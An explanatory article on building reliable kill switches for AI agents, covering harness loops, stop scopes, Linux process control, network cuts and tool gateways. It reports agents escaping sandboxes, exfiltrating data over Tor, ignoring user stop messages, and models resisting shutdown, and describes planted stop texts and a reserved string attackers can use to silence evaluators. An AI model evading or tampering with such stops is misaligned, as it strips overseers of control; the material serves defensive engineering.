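# Kill switches for AI agents: stopping a session, an agent or a tool, and making the stop reliable

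## How an AI agent runs and what there is to stop

A kill switch for an AI agent is a control that stops a running agent, whatever its model outputs. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work through a task in many steps, taking actions such as reading files, writing to customers or paying bills. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes systems that run without continuous human intervention and in some cases start further agents by themselves. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent may be partway through a task when nobody is typing.

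Demand for kill switches rose in 2026, especially after OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to ensure they can halt agents immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. By then, security vendors, who profit from such worries, were selling products to meet the demand. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) reports the pitch that companies want to stop one agent without stopping the rest.

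### The loop

Engineers call the ordinary program around the model the harness. It runs the loop, executes tool calls and returns their results to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses the word for the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but other agents have much the same design.

Suppose a company uses an agent in accounts payable, the office that checks and pays suppliers' invoices. The agent has one tool that reads invoices, one that changes suppliers' records, including their bank details, and one that sends payments. A clerk asks it to deal with a new invoice from a printing firm. The steps below follow *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for a toolkit that developers use to build agents on its Claude models.

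1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the definitions of the three tools, the conversation so far and the clerk's message, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a piece of structured text with the tool's name ("read invoice") and its arguments (the invoice number).
3. The harness runs the tool and collects the result.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This time the model returns a call to pay £4,200, and the harness runs that too.
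5. When the model returns a reply with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the clerk reads the reply.

The model only outputs text, and other software turns that text into a payment. That software can check a request before acting on it. In Strands Agents, another toolkit, the harness validates each request and looks the tool up in a registry before running it, according to the documentation. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers add hooks, functions that run in the developer's own process and can block a call before it executes. Blocking a payment does not end the loop or stop the session, however. The model receives the rejection as if it were a result and, Anthropic says, typically tries a different approach.

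Some tools run outside the harness. Bolin lists a web search that OpenAI's model interface provides, and tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside services to agents. Codex sandboxes its own command-line tool but not MCP tools, which are "responsible for enforcing their own guardrails". A company's payment tool would probably be of this kind, a separate service that the harness calls over the network.

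The loop can also run for a long time without human involvement. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Anthropic's toolkit doesn't limit round trips or spending unless the developer sets a limit. Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything from the user's message to the final reply, while Anthropic uses it to mean one round trip between model and tools. "Stop after the current turn" could therefore mean stopping after the next tool result or after several hundred.

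### Where the history, the helpers and the keys live

Codex sends the whole conversation history with every request. OpenAI's interface has an option that would avoid this, but Bolin explains that Codex doesn't use it, mainly to keep each request independent of the last. A session's continuity therefore depends mostly on its transcript, which is stored wherever the harness writes it. Anthropic's toolkit writes the transcript to local disk and can also copy it to a store the developer chooses. Another machine can then resume the session from that copy, even if the original process has died.

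Agent harnesses often run in the same container (an isolated package of software that starts and stops as a unit) as their credentials and the files they work on. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* points out that when such a container dies, the run ends too. Anthropic's hosted service instead runs the harness apart from the sandbox where code executes, and keeps the session as an append-only log. This design is better for long jobs, but an operator who kills one component can't assume that the agent has stopped.

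An agent can start sub-agents to do parts of its task, and each one runs its own loop. In Anthropic's design, a sub-agent ordinarily starts with a fresh conversation, cannot see its parent's, and returns only its final response. If the clerk tells the parent to hold all payments to the printing firm, a sub-agent already at work does not automatically receive that message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that sub-agents and long chains of delegation are not always visible to operators. Operators need some knowledge of the product to find them. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes separate commands in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for viewing background sessions, anything running in the background of the current session, and scripted workflows that may involve many sub-agents.

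Some of an agent's work may not have started yet. A message that a user sends while the agent is busy waits in a queue. In Anthropic's toolkit, a message still in the queue when the session hits its limit on round trips starts a new turn and resets the count to zero, so that limit alone is a poor way to end a session. Work can also be scheduled. Claude Code can keep schedules in the cloud, in the desktop application or inside an open session. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes the cloud version, called a routine, as a research preview. A routine stores a prompt with its connections to outside services and runs it on a timetable, on a call from another program or on an event in a code repository. Every run creates a new session, proceeds without approval prompts and continues when the user's laptop is closed. Deleting the routine leaves its past sessions in the user's list.

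An agent may also have credentials, the keys and tokens that outside services accept as proof of permission. These may be settings in the environment where the agent runs, or they may belong to a person. A routine, for example, acts through its owner's linked accounts, so its messages and code changes carry the owner's name. UK guidance reported by Infosecurity Magazine includes four kinds of access in what an agent could damage: API keys (passwords for programs), OAuth grants (a user's standing permission for one program to act in another), SSH keys for logging in to servers, and sessions that are already logged in. All four can work whether or not a particular process is running. Organisations sometimes share one static key among several agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate warns against because it makes theft easier. Sharing a key also makes stopping an agent harder, because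 the key doesn't identify which agent is calling the service.

### Session, agent and tool

The accounts-payable agent has 40 sessions open. Each session is one run or conversation, with its own identifier, history and work in progress. In the printing firm's session, the model has requested two sub-agents, one to compare invoices with purchase orders and one to look for duplicates. Each session and sub-agent runs its own loop, so 42 loops are running under one agent. The agent shares its payment tool with the company's expenses and refunds agents.

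We can describe each tool call by its session *s*, agent *a* and tool *t*. A stop consists of a rule about which calls to refuse and a list of processes, queued messages and scheduled jobs to shut down. Stopping a session means refusing every call with that *s*, whatever the tool. Stopping an agent means refusing every call with that *a*, including calls from future sessions. Stopping a tool means refusing every call with that *t*, whichever agent makes it.

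| Stop | What it covers in the example | What it leaves running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The printing firm's session | One main loop and its two sub-agents | The other 39 sessions, and any new ones |
| The accounts-payable agent | All 40 sessions, both sub-agents, queued and scheduled runs | Payments by the expenses and refunds agents |
| The payment tool | Payments by all three agents | All 42 loops, which can still read invoices and change supplier records |

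Each session belongs to one agent, but different agents can share a tool, so stops can't simply be ranked from small to large. If someone has tricked an agent into replacing suppliers' bank details, stopping the payment tool blocks the theft but leaves the agent free to corrupt more records, which will misdirect money once payments resume. Stopping the agent prevents further changes but doesn't stop another agent from sending a refund to an account that has already been altered.

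The labels must also link each sub-agent's calls to the parent session. If the harness gives each sub-agent a new session identifier and leaves the parent's identifier off its calls, stopping the printing firm's session will leave two of its three loops running.

Products differ in what they let an operator stop. MuleSoft's kill switch can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, which doesn't list tools as a separate option. Being able to stop a tool would matter in a case like one that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine, where an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad privileges and uses them to approve payments. Ending the session in which someone noticed the attack would achieve little if the next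 session used the same tool.

### What a closed window leaves running

Suppose the clerk sees that the printing firm's invoice is forged and closes the browser tab. The tab only displayed the conversation. If the harness runs on a company server, as it would for most shared office agents, the loop keeps running and the agent sends the next payment with nobody watching.

An engineer then ends the harness process for that session. The effect depends on how the process ends. In Anthropic's toolkit, one status message announces that the loop will end after the current turn because the host is exiting, which leaves room for a tool call the model has already requested. A forced kill ends the loop sooner. Either way, a good deal can survive it:

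- A payment request that the harness had already sent is now with the payment service. A commentary in Gulf News makes this point about a hypothetical payment workflow: the business has to find out whether the instruction is pending, completed or still possible to stop.
- The two sub-agents die if they share the process. If they run as processes of their own, they continue, and one of them may hold the payment tool.
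- The stored transcript is intact. Software that restarts failed jobs may load it on another machine and continue from the last recorded step, because to such software a deliberate kill can look the same as a crash.
- Messages in an outside queue wait for the next process, and tonight's scheduled run will open a new session under the same agent.
- The agent's key to the payment service still works for anything that holds a copy.
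- The other 39 sessions never depended on this process, and some of them may be reading forgeries from the same sender.

Gulf News observes that stopping further changes does not correct earlier ones, so any supplier record the session had already changed also stays changed. A dashboard that shows no activity can suggest that the problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

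What has to be stopped depends on the agent's design. If an agent keeps its harness, sub-agents and queue in a single container, with no scheduled work and no stored transcript, stopping the container prevents any further calls, but doesn't undo those already sent. Most of the features that make an agent dependable over long jobs, such as separate parts, saved state and automatic restarts, also make a crude kill less effective.

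### Stopping an agent and withdrawing a model

Much of the public argument about kill switches is about cutting off a model from everyone who uses it, rather than stopping a single session, agent or tool. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The developer or a government would make the decision, and every customer would be affected. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows built on a model that suddenly became unavailable "could be disrupted overnight".

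A company stops its accounts-payable agent by ending the processes it runs for the agent, refusing the agent's tool calls and revoking the agent's keys. The model continues to serve the company's other agents and thousands of users outside the company.

Withdrawing the model would be a blunt and incomplete way to stop that agent. The 42 loops would get no more output from that model and so could propose no new calls, but the payment already sent would still go through, and the keys would stay valid. The harness might also soon resume with another model. Bolin notes that the address to which Codex sends its model requests is a setting, and that any service with the same interface will work, so an operator or an automatic fallback could connect the same harness, history and tools to a different model. Gulf News points out that a provider's control over its own service doesn't extend to copies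 of a model that other people run on their own machines. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is close to impossible to build today. He advised IT teams to control the agents they run and keep other people's agents out.

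## What makes a halt deterministic

A company that controls its agent's processes, tool calls and keys can stop the agent whatever the model outputs. The stop begins with a kill record, a stored entry that marks a session, agent or tool as stopped. The record takes effect at an enforcement point, which is software outside the model, such as the harness or a gateway in front of the payment service, that can refuse an action or end a process. A halt is deterministic if, once the kill record has reached an enforcement point, that point refuses every action the record covers, regardless of the model's output.

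A kill switch is deterministic when the model's output has no influence on whether the switch refuses the agent's actions. Programmers usually use the word differently, to mean that the same input always gives the same output. Language models mostly don't meet that definition, because they choose their words partly at random. Meeting it wouldn't make them any easier to stop, since a model that ignored the word "stop" every time would also be deterministic in that sense.

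In the accounts-payable example, the check could be a few lines of code. Before a payment request goes out, the code compares its labels (the session *s*, the agent *a* and the tool *t*) with the kill records and blocks the request if any label matches. The check doesn't take the model's arguments as input, so a persuasive case for paying the printing firm at once has no effect on the result. The labels have to come from the harness. If the model fills in its own session number, as it fills in the amount and the payee, a wrong number can get a payment past the check.

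### A bound on the stop

Suppose a manager orders a stop at time *t*. Let *S* be the scope, meaning the set of running things that the stop covers, and let *D* be a length of time that the engineers have committed to in advance. The property is then:

*No enforcement point admits an action in S after t + D.*

A halt is deterministic if the system admits no action later than a fixed time *D* after the kill is issued, until someone with authority lifts the stop. Admitting an action means letting it past the check. *D* can't be zero, because the kill record takes time to travel, and the slowest delivery largely determines how big *D* must be. *D* must also be a maximum, so a team whose stops "usually take two seconds" has no bound yet. Even a thousand prompt stops can't prove that a system's halt is deterministic, because a single payment admitted after the deadline would show that it isn't.

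Engineers can measure two durations for a particular stop, both starting at the stop order. The cut-off time lasts until the enforcement points admit no new action in scope. The settling time lasts until the last effect of an already admitted action has occurred.

Suppose the manager stops the printing firm's session at 14:00:00. The kill record reaches the payment gateway at 14:00:02 and the gateway for supplier records at 14:00:04, so the cut-off time is four seconds. But the payment gateway had admitted a payment at 14:00:01, and the bank credits it to the printing firm at 14:20, so the settling time is 20 minutes. The company loses £4,200, even if it had promised a *D* of five seconds and met it.

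A company can often bound the cut-off time because it runs the enforcement points. The settling time may have no bound, because it depends on banks, mail servers and other systems that others own.

### The decision to stop and the stop itself

This property is measured from the moment the order to halt is given. The order comes from a trigger, which may be a person, a rule or a detector. Detectors make mistakes, and many are language models, but a probabilistic detector can still set off a deterministic halt. For example, a monitor that estimates the probability of fraud at only 80% can write a kill record, and the gateway will then refuse every payment in scope. If the monitor misses the fraud and no record is written, the gateway won't stop the payments, even though it is working correctly.

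On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around the limits on its internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An instant alert would have shortened the incident, which lasted nearly three hours, by at most 15 minutes.

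Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the missing shutdown also confused the people watching about whether the run should have been stopped at all. Staff who expect dangerous runs to be stopped automatically may assume that a run still going is acceptable.

Ten days earlier, Axios had described a new OpenAI procedure in which an AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff to apparent danger. The responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. CyberScoop reports instead that the 30 minutes apply to alerting the staff, and adds that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically. In both accounts, the rule is to pause if an alarm is unresolved, so the monitor can be fallible, but something still has to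 carry out the pause.

### Telling the model to stop

Sending an agent a message is the obvious way to stop it, but doesn't always work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent program that ran on a Mac mini in her home. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway, and messaging it didn't stop it.

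Willison (2026), a programmer, describes on his weblog a screenshot she posted of her messages to the agent. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and told it to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying that she could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a later message in which she told the agent that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

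All of these accounts rest on Yue's own posts. They agree that the agent failed to stop but differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails.

Yue's instructions failed twice. Her original order to wait for approval was lost when the harness compacted the conversation, replacing a long history with a shorter version that fits the model's limits. Her trial inbox had been too small to trigger compaction. Her later messages then didn't stop the model in time. The screenshot doesn't show whether the model read them and carried on or whether they were waiting in a queue while it worked. The difference hardly matters for a kill switch, because in both cases the stop depended on the model receiving a message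 and acting on it, which killing the processes did not require.

OpenClaw already recognised some stop phrases. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added more, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which she had typed (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention her case, but the date and the phrases strongly suggest a connection. OpenClaw's help pages now list about 20 English phrases that abort a running task.

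It is better to have ordinary code compare the user's message with a list of stop phrases, because the model then has no part in the decision. But the phrase has to be the whole message, so a frightened user who types "stop, that's my personal email" has presumably sent the model another instruction to interpret. A stop button would avoid this problem.

In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. This is another reason not to make a stop depend on the model's compliance, though a lost instruction is enough to explain Yue's case.

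### Stopping text in the agent's inputs

A stop message can also come from the material an agent reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text planted in a web page can halt an agent that is doing harm. They considered a website owner who wants to stop someone else's agent and can edit the page but not the agent's software.

The researchers' benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful requests in eight scenarios, including harvesting personal data, harassment and scanning sites for security holes. Each request uses one of ten jailbreak patterns, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. The stopping text always appeared on the second page the agent opened. The researchers tested three agents on each of Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6: an ordinary text agent, one that could also see images, and one with standing instructions to ignore stop signals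 in web pages. They also tested a Qwen variant whose safety training other developers had removed.

Models sometimes refuse a harmful request before reading any stopping text, so Lee and colleagues left those runs out of their main measure. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests before reading the text, then halts on 30 of the other 60 as soon as it reads it, the halt rate is 50%. Lee and colleagues also gave a GPT-5.2 agent 250 legitimate tasks on pages containing the same texts.

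| Text in the page | Average halt rate on harmful tasks, all models | Legitimate tasks completed, GPT-5.2 only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, a text found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal notice citing computer-misuse laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A character string optimised against another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

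AutoGuard had the highest halt rate, 98.1%, against the image-reading agent on Grok-4.3. Most rates were far lower and depended heavily on the model. Averaged over all four texts, the halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. Standing instructions to ignore stop signals cut AutoGuard's average to 16.4%. Removing the safety training affected the texts less uniformly. AutoGuard still halted 39.5% of runs on the model without it, while the legal notice halted almost none.

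Even 98.1% would be poor for a kill switch. If each of the accounts-payable agent's 40 sessions halted independently with that probability, all 40 would halt only about 46% of the time. Sessions that share a model and a prompt wouldn't be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Either way, nobody could state a *D* after which the payments are sure to have ended.

The results in the last column of the table are just as bad. The handwritten command stopped nearly every legitimate task, because it tells any agent that reads it to stop. AutoGuard did better, probably because Lee and colleagues designed it to lead the model to judge its own task illegitimate, but the agent still lost almost three-quarters of its normal performance. A company can't stop just one session this way if its other sessions read the same page.

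These figures are upper bounds in one respect, because the experiment guaranteed that the agent would see the text. A real agent may never open the page, or may cut the text out when it converts the page for the model. Each combination of model, agent and text ran only once through the set of requests, and all the tests involved web browsing, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other agents. Lee and colleagues recorded whether an agent halted but did not check whether the harm would otherwise have succeeded.

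The researchers didn't test checks on tool calls or shutdowns by the model's provider, so their results are not evidence against either. They compare a kill switch to a factory's emergency-stop button, where the ability to halt a process belongs to its surroundings rather than to the process itself. Text in a web page is also part of the surroundings, but it stops an agent only if the model complies. A company stopping its own agent has better options, though a website owner may not.

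### A string that ends the model's reply

Some strings stop a model without relying on its judgement. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, the security researcher Olejnik describes a reserved string for Anthropic's Claude models that ends the reply with a refusal whenever it appears in the prompt. A refusal contains no tool call, so the harness has nothing to run.

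This looks much closer to a deterministic halt, and it may be one for a single model call. But a kill switch has to block actions, and this blocks only a reply. It leaves the same gaps as withdrawing the model, and sub-agents with their own prompts also keep running.

A more serious problem is that anyone who can get text into the prompt can use the string. In Olejnik's example, an automated assessment takes in a document or source code. If the author has put the string in a footer or comment, the model's reply ends before the checks run. If the model's job is to choose which tools run and in what order, it stops before choosing any, so no tools are called and no evidence is collected. The log can look like that of a normal completion unless the controlling program treats the stop as an error.

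Even a perfectly reliable stop can make a system less safe. Suppose the accounts-payable agent passes each invoice to a second agent that checks for fraud. If a forger adds the string in small print, the fraud check ends at once, and a surrounding program that treats the absence of an objection as approval will pay the invoice.

Olejnik recommends filtering out reserved strings before the harness assembles the prompt and keeping untrusted text away from instructions. He also recommends isolating jobs, so that one refusal can't suppress a whole batch, and marking an interrupted assessment as incomplete and retrying it by another route. These are sensible ways to protect an evaluator, but they remove most of the string's value as a kill switch. The filter would remove the operator's string along with forged ones, and the retry would restart work that the operator had meant to end. The operator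 could insert the string after the filter, but a few lines of code there could skip the model call instead.

### What fixed rules leave open

The weakness of these three designs helps vendors make a case against a wider range of safeguards. *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* (Ewing, 2026) argues that confidence scores, output filters and second models acting as judges are "structurally useless" as security, because they use one guessing system to check another. Ewing's product, Exogram, instead checks every proposed action against an explicit list of permitted operations, rolls back any action that changes the environment by more than a set amount, and logs everything in a tamper-proof ledger.

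Ewing is right that no wording can change the result of a list lookup, whereas a forged invoice that misleads one model may well mislead a second. But if the list permits payments to suppliers, it permits this one. Ewing faults guardrails for passing actions that are well formed but wrong, and a list of permitted operations would pass many of the same actions. Rollback depends on a threshold that somebody had to judge in advance, and it can't unsend an email. Somebody or something must still detect that the invoice is forged, and that will often be one of the fallible detectors Ewing dismisses.

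He also reports that his checks take a median of 4.83 milliseconds, which is a vendor's figure for his own product. A median can't give an upper bound on *D*, because *D* depends on the slowest check.

The bound can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. If the payment gateway loses its connection at 13:59, a kill record written at 14:00 can't reach it, and it may keep admitting payments. No fixed *D* can be guaranteed during an outage of unknown length unless the gateway starts refusing payments after too long without contact, which would also block legitimate payments.

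Clock errors can delay a halt and make the log misleading. Suppose a kill record takes effect "from 14:00:00" and the gateway's clock is 30 seconds slow. If the gateway checks that time against its own clock, it will admit payments for 30 seconds longer than the manager intended and log them all as sent before the stop. If it applies the kill record on arrival instead, the slow clock no longer delays the halt, but the log is still misleading.

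The code around the check can be wrong too. A harness might check the kill record and then leave the payment in a queue for a minute before sending it, so the money leaves long after the deadline even though the check worked. Someone may have added a second route to the payment service and forgotten to put a check on it. An automatic shutdown may also not happen, as OpenAI found in September.

Engineers can look for most of these faults with ordinary tests, because the faults don't depend on what the model writes. But if the agent's tools can edit the kill record, change the gateway's settings or restart a process that an operator has ended, the model's output can affect the refusal even though the code that refuses runs outside the model.

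## Where a stop takes effect: the program, the sandbox, the network and the gateway

James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force set out a test for this problem. It described a reference monitor, a component that checks a program's attempts to use protected resources. The monitor has to meet three conditions. The system must invoke it on every attempt. The programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it meets the first two.

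An operator can stop an agent in the harness, in the operating system that runs the harness, on the network, or at a gateway in front of the models and tools. A stop at each of these enforcement points leaves something different running. Suppose the company has given its accounts-payable agent a fourth tool, which runs scripts in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to everything outside it. The agent has used it to start a script that pays 300 approved invoices, one every ten seconds, so the whole batch takes 50 minutes. Five minutes in, with 30 payments sent, a manager discovers that many of the invoices are forged and orders a stop.

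### A flag that the harness checks

The simplest stop is a flag, such as a database field that marks the session as stopped. The harness reads it at fixed points in the loop, usually before each request to the model and before each tool call, and exits if the flag is set. Programmers call this cooperative cancellation because the running program has to check the flag and stop itself. It is the tidiest of the four stops because the harness can identify the session it is running. It can end that session without affecting the other 39, save its place and notify the clerk of what happened.

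The flag has no effect between checks. If the harness has sent a payment request and is waiting for the reply, it won't check the flag until the reply arrives or the wait times out. If the timeout is ten minutes, the bound *D* is at least ten minutes. Engineers can reduce *D* by having the harness abandon the wait when the flag changes, although the payment service will still have the request.

Many agent toolkits are written in Python. Cancelling a task in Python's built-in asyncio library raises an exception inside the task, but only when the task next hands control back to the library. A blocking call, which makes everything else in the program wait, delays the exception until the call returns. The task's code can also catch the exception. A broad error handler, written to keep an agent running through network faults, may treat the cancellation as another fault and retry.

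Threads are harder still to stop. A harness often moves a blocking call into a thread, a separate line of execution inside the same process, so the rest of the program can continue. Python has no supported way to kill a thread from outside. Cancelling the task that is waiting for the thread doesn't stop the thread itself, so the harness may report that the session has stopped while the thread is still processing a list of payments.

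The batch script doesn't read the flag either, unless somebody programmed it to. If the tool started the script in the background and returned, the harness can exit cleanly and the script will still make 270 more payments.

A stop flag that the harness checks is easier for an agent to tamper with than the other controls. Where the harness shares a container with the agent's files and commands, a script with the same user rights as the harness can edit a flag stored in a file, or change the settings that the harness will load next time. Moving the flag to a database that the agent can only read protects the flag but not the code that reads it. The check may be three lines long, but whether it runs depends on the rest of the harness and on every tool that runs inside it, so somebody would have to verify all of that code. Setting a flag is a good way to request a stop, provided that a more forceful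 stop follows if the session hasn't ended within a fixed time.

### Ending the process or the container

On Linux, which most servers run, operators end a process by sending it a signal. SIGTERM is a request to exit, which the program can ignore or carry out after saving its work. If the harness finishes its current turn, in Bolin's sense of the word, before exiting, it could make several hundred more tool calls. With SIGKILL, the kernel (the core of the operating system) ends the process without running any more of its code.

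Even SIGKILL can seem to fail when a process is in an uninterruptible wait inside the kernel, for example for a faulty disk or a network file server. Linux can't remove the process until the wait ends, so it stays in the operator's list as though it were alive. It can't start another payment, because it runs none of its own instructions during the wait and the kernel ends it before it can resume. But the write it was waiting for may still complete.

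Child processes are a more common problem. SIGKILL ends only the process that receives it. If an operator kills the harness, Linux gives the batch script it started a new parent, and the script keeps running. Operators can signal a group of related processes at once, but a process can leave its group with a single system call, and programs designed to run in the background routinely do.

Control groups, or cgroups, the Linux feature that containers use to limit memory and processor time, solve most of this. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup and stays there even if it detaches from its parent. Since 2021, writing 1 to a file called `cgroup.kill` has made the kernel send SIGKILL to every process in the group and in any groups below it. This includes processes that start during the kill, so a script can't escape by launching copies of itself. An operator who wants evidence can freeze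 the group first, which halts its processes and keeps their memory intact for inspection.

The agent can still run a process outside its cgroup by asking another program to start it. A scheduler such as cron, or the container software, would start the new process in a different cgroup. Some development setups give an agent access to the container software's control socket so that it can build and test containers. Any container the agent starts that way will keep running after the agent's own container stops.

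When a container's first process dies, the kernel kills the others in the container, so detached scripts normally die too. The kernel also discards a SIGTERM sent to that first process unless the program has installed a handler for the signal. A harness that runs as the first process without a handler will therefore keep running until it receives SIGKILL.

Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, sends both signals with a delay between them. When an operator deletes a pod (one or more containers that run together), Kubernetes runs any configured shutdown script, sends SIGTERM, and sends SIGKILL when the grace period runs out. The default grace period is 30 seconds, long enough for three more payments. Developers of long-running agents may have raised it to an hour so that routine maintenance doesn't destroy work. If so, the operator has to override it in an emergency.

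An operator in a hurry may force the deletion of a pod with no grace period. Kubernetes then removes the pod's entry from its records without waiting for the machine to confirm that the containers have stopped. If the machine has lost contact, the list of pods will be empty while the payments continue. A grace period of one second, without the force option, is nearly as quick and doesn't delete the entry early.

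### Controllers that restart what an operator has killed

Companies usually have a Kubernetes controller start their pods. The controller compares the number of copies that should be running with the number that are, and starts more if there are too few. If someone kills the accounts-payable pod, the controller starts a replacement, often within seconds, and the new harness may load the stored transcript and continue.

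The operator therefore has to set the target to zero before killing anything. Some companies also use a tool that copies settings from a code repository every few minutes, and it may set the target back to one. Suspending a Kubernetes schedule prevents later runs but doesn't stop the current one, which needs a separate command. On a single Linux machine, a service stopped with the service manager systemd's own stop command stays stopped, but systemd may restart it if someone kills the process directly.

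Tracking down every program that might restart an agent is unreliable, because somebody will eventually add another. A safer design has each new harness process check the kill records before it loads a session and exit if one matches. The controller may then keep starting new processes every few minutes, but this is harmless because each one exits before loading the session.

Ending a process doesn't fit Anderson's description neatly, because the kernel removes the program that would have requested the payment instead of checking the individual payment. On one machine, the first two conditions hold fairly well, since every process depends on the kernel to run and an ordinary process can't alter it. The third is far from met, because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and researchers regularly find flaws that let a program break out of a container.

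The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in interim advice published on 20 August 2026 that agents could escape a sandbox by finding and exploiting weaknesses in technical controls, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The agency recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. It also grades levels of isolation, from running an agent alongside other work with no separation to giving it dedicated hardware. Dedicated hardware is expensive for an office agent, but an operator can switch it off without interrupting anything else.

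### Cutting the network or the link to the model

The NCSC thinks stopping the AI process will not always be enough to halt an agent. According to Turner, it also calls for controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. The NCSC describes the advice as interim, and formal guidance will replace it.

To cut the network, an operator changes a rule in a firewall or a proxy (a server that relays traffic). New connections then fail, but open ones may survive because many firewalls check a connection only when it begins. If the batch script opened one connection to the payment service at the start, it could send all 270 remaining payments over that connection. The operator also has to drop the open connections.

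A network cut also leaves the agent free to do anything that doesn't need the network, such as deleting files in its sandbox. Some programs store failed requests and resend them later. If the batch script does this, the payments will go out when the network comes back, so somebody should kill the script before restoring the connection.

Blocking an agent's traffic works only if all of it passes through the point where the operator blocks it. In July 2026, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent under test had also proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped all related evaluations.

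Blocking known bad destinations works poorly against Tor, which passes traffic through thousands of changing relays. The NCSC recommends denying connections by default where possible and allowing only those on a list, which would block any Tor relay not on the list. But many companies that build software would put GitHub on the list, and then the malicious proposal would have gone through. For such cases, the NCSC suggests proxies that can interpret the service's requests and hold unusual ones for a person to approve.

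Cutting only the link to the model prevents new tool calls, but the batch script keeps running because it doesn't need the model once it has started. If the manager cuts the link five minutes into the batch, the script will go on paying forged invoices for another 45 minutes. The remaining 270 payments, averaging £4,200 each, total £1,134,000. Meanwhile, anyone watching the agent's model usage will see it fall to zero and may conclude that the agent has stopped.

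The model may also run inside the company's own network. The NCSC's four-level scale for network restrictions starts at unrestricted access, and its strictest level allows no external access and uses a locally hosted model. That level is the safest in most respects, but it leaves no outside link to the model to cut, so the company needs a separate way to stop the model server. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises separating the agent's execution from its supporting infrastructure and from the model service where possible, which would make it easier to build a way to stop the server.

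Firewalls mostly identify machines by network address. If all 42 of the agent's loops run on one server, they share an address, and a rule meant to block only the printing firm's session will cut off the other 39 sessions too. Giving each session its own container and address avoids this.

A network filter can come close to a reference monitor, but only if it is the sandbox's only way out, runs on equipment the agent has no credentials for, and has a list of permitted destinations short enough for one person to read. A company firewall that has collected thousands of rules over the years has too many for one person to read, and it often leaves the sandbox other ways out because nobody remembers what all the exceptions are for.

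### Refusing calls at a gateway

A gateway is a server that receives requests from harnesses and forwards them to models or tools. It reads the content of each request, while a firewall can usually inspect little more than the traffic's destination. The gateway can therefore block a payment by one agent and allow an identical payment by another.

MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a simple stop of this kind. MintMCP sells a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an administrator can disable all of an organisation's tool traffic with a single toggle. The gateway then rejects every MCP tool call routed through it, with an error message that gives the reason. Agents that use ordinary web requests get an equivalent refusal. Open sessions fail on their next request, and the stop covers human users as well as agents. MintMCP claims that the change takes effect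 with no delay. The audit log and the administrators' pages keep working, so staff can investigate while the tools are off.

Stopping all of an organisation's tools is a drastic response to one forged batch. The expenses and refunds agents would also lose their tools, as would employees who connect through the same gateway. MintMCP has narrower controls for a single tool or a single group of connections, and recommends the organisation-wide toggle for emergencies such as stolen credentials or runaway activity.

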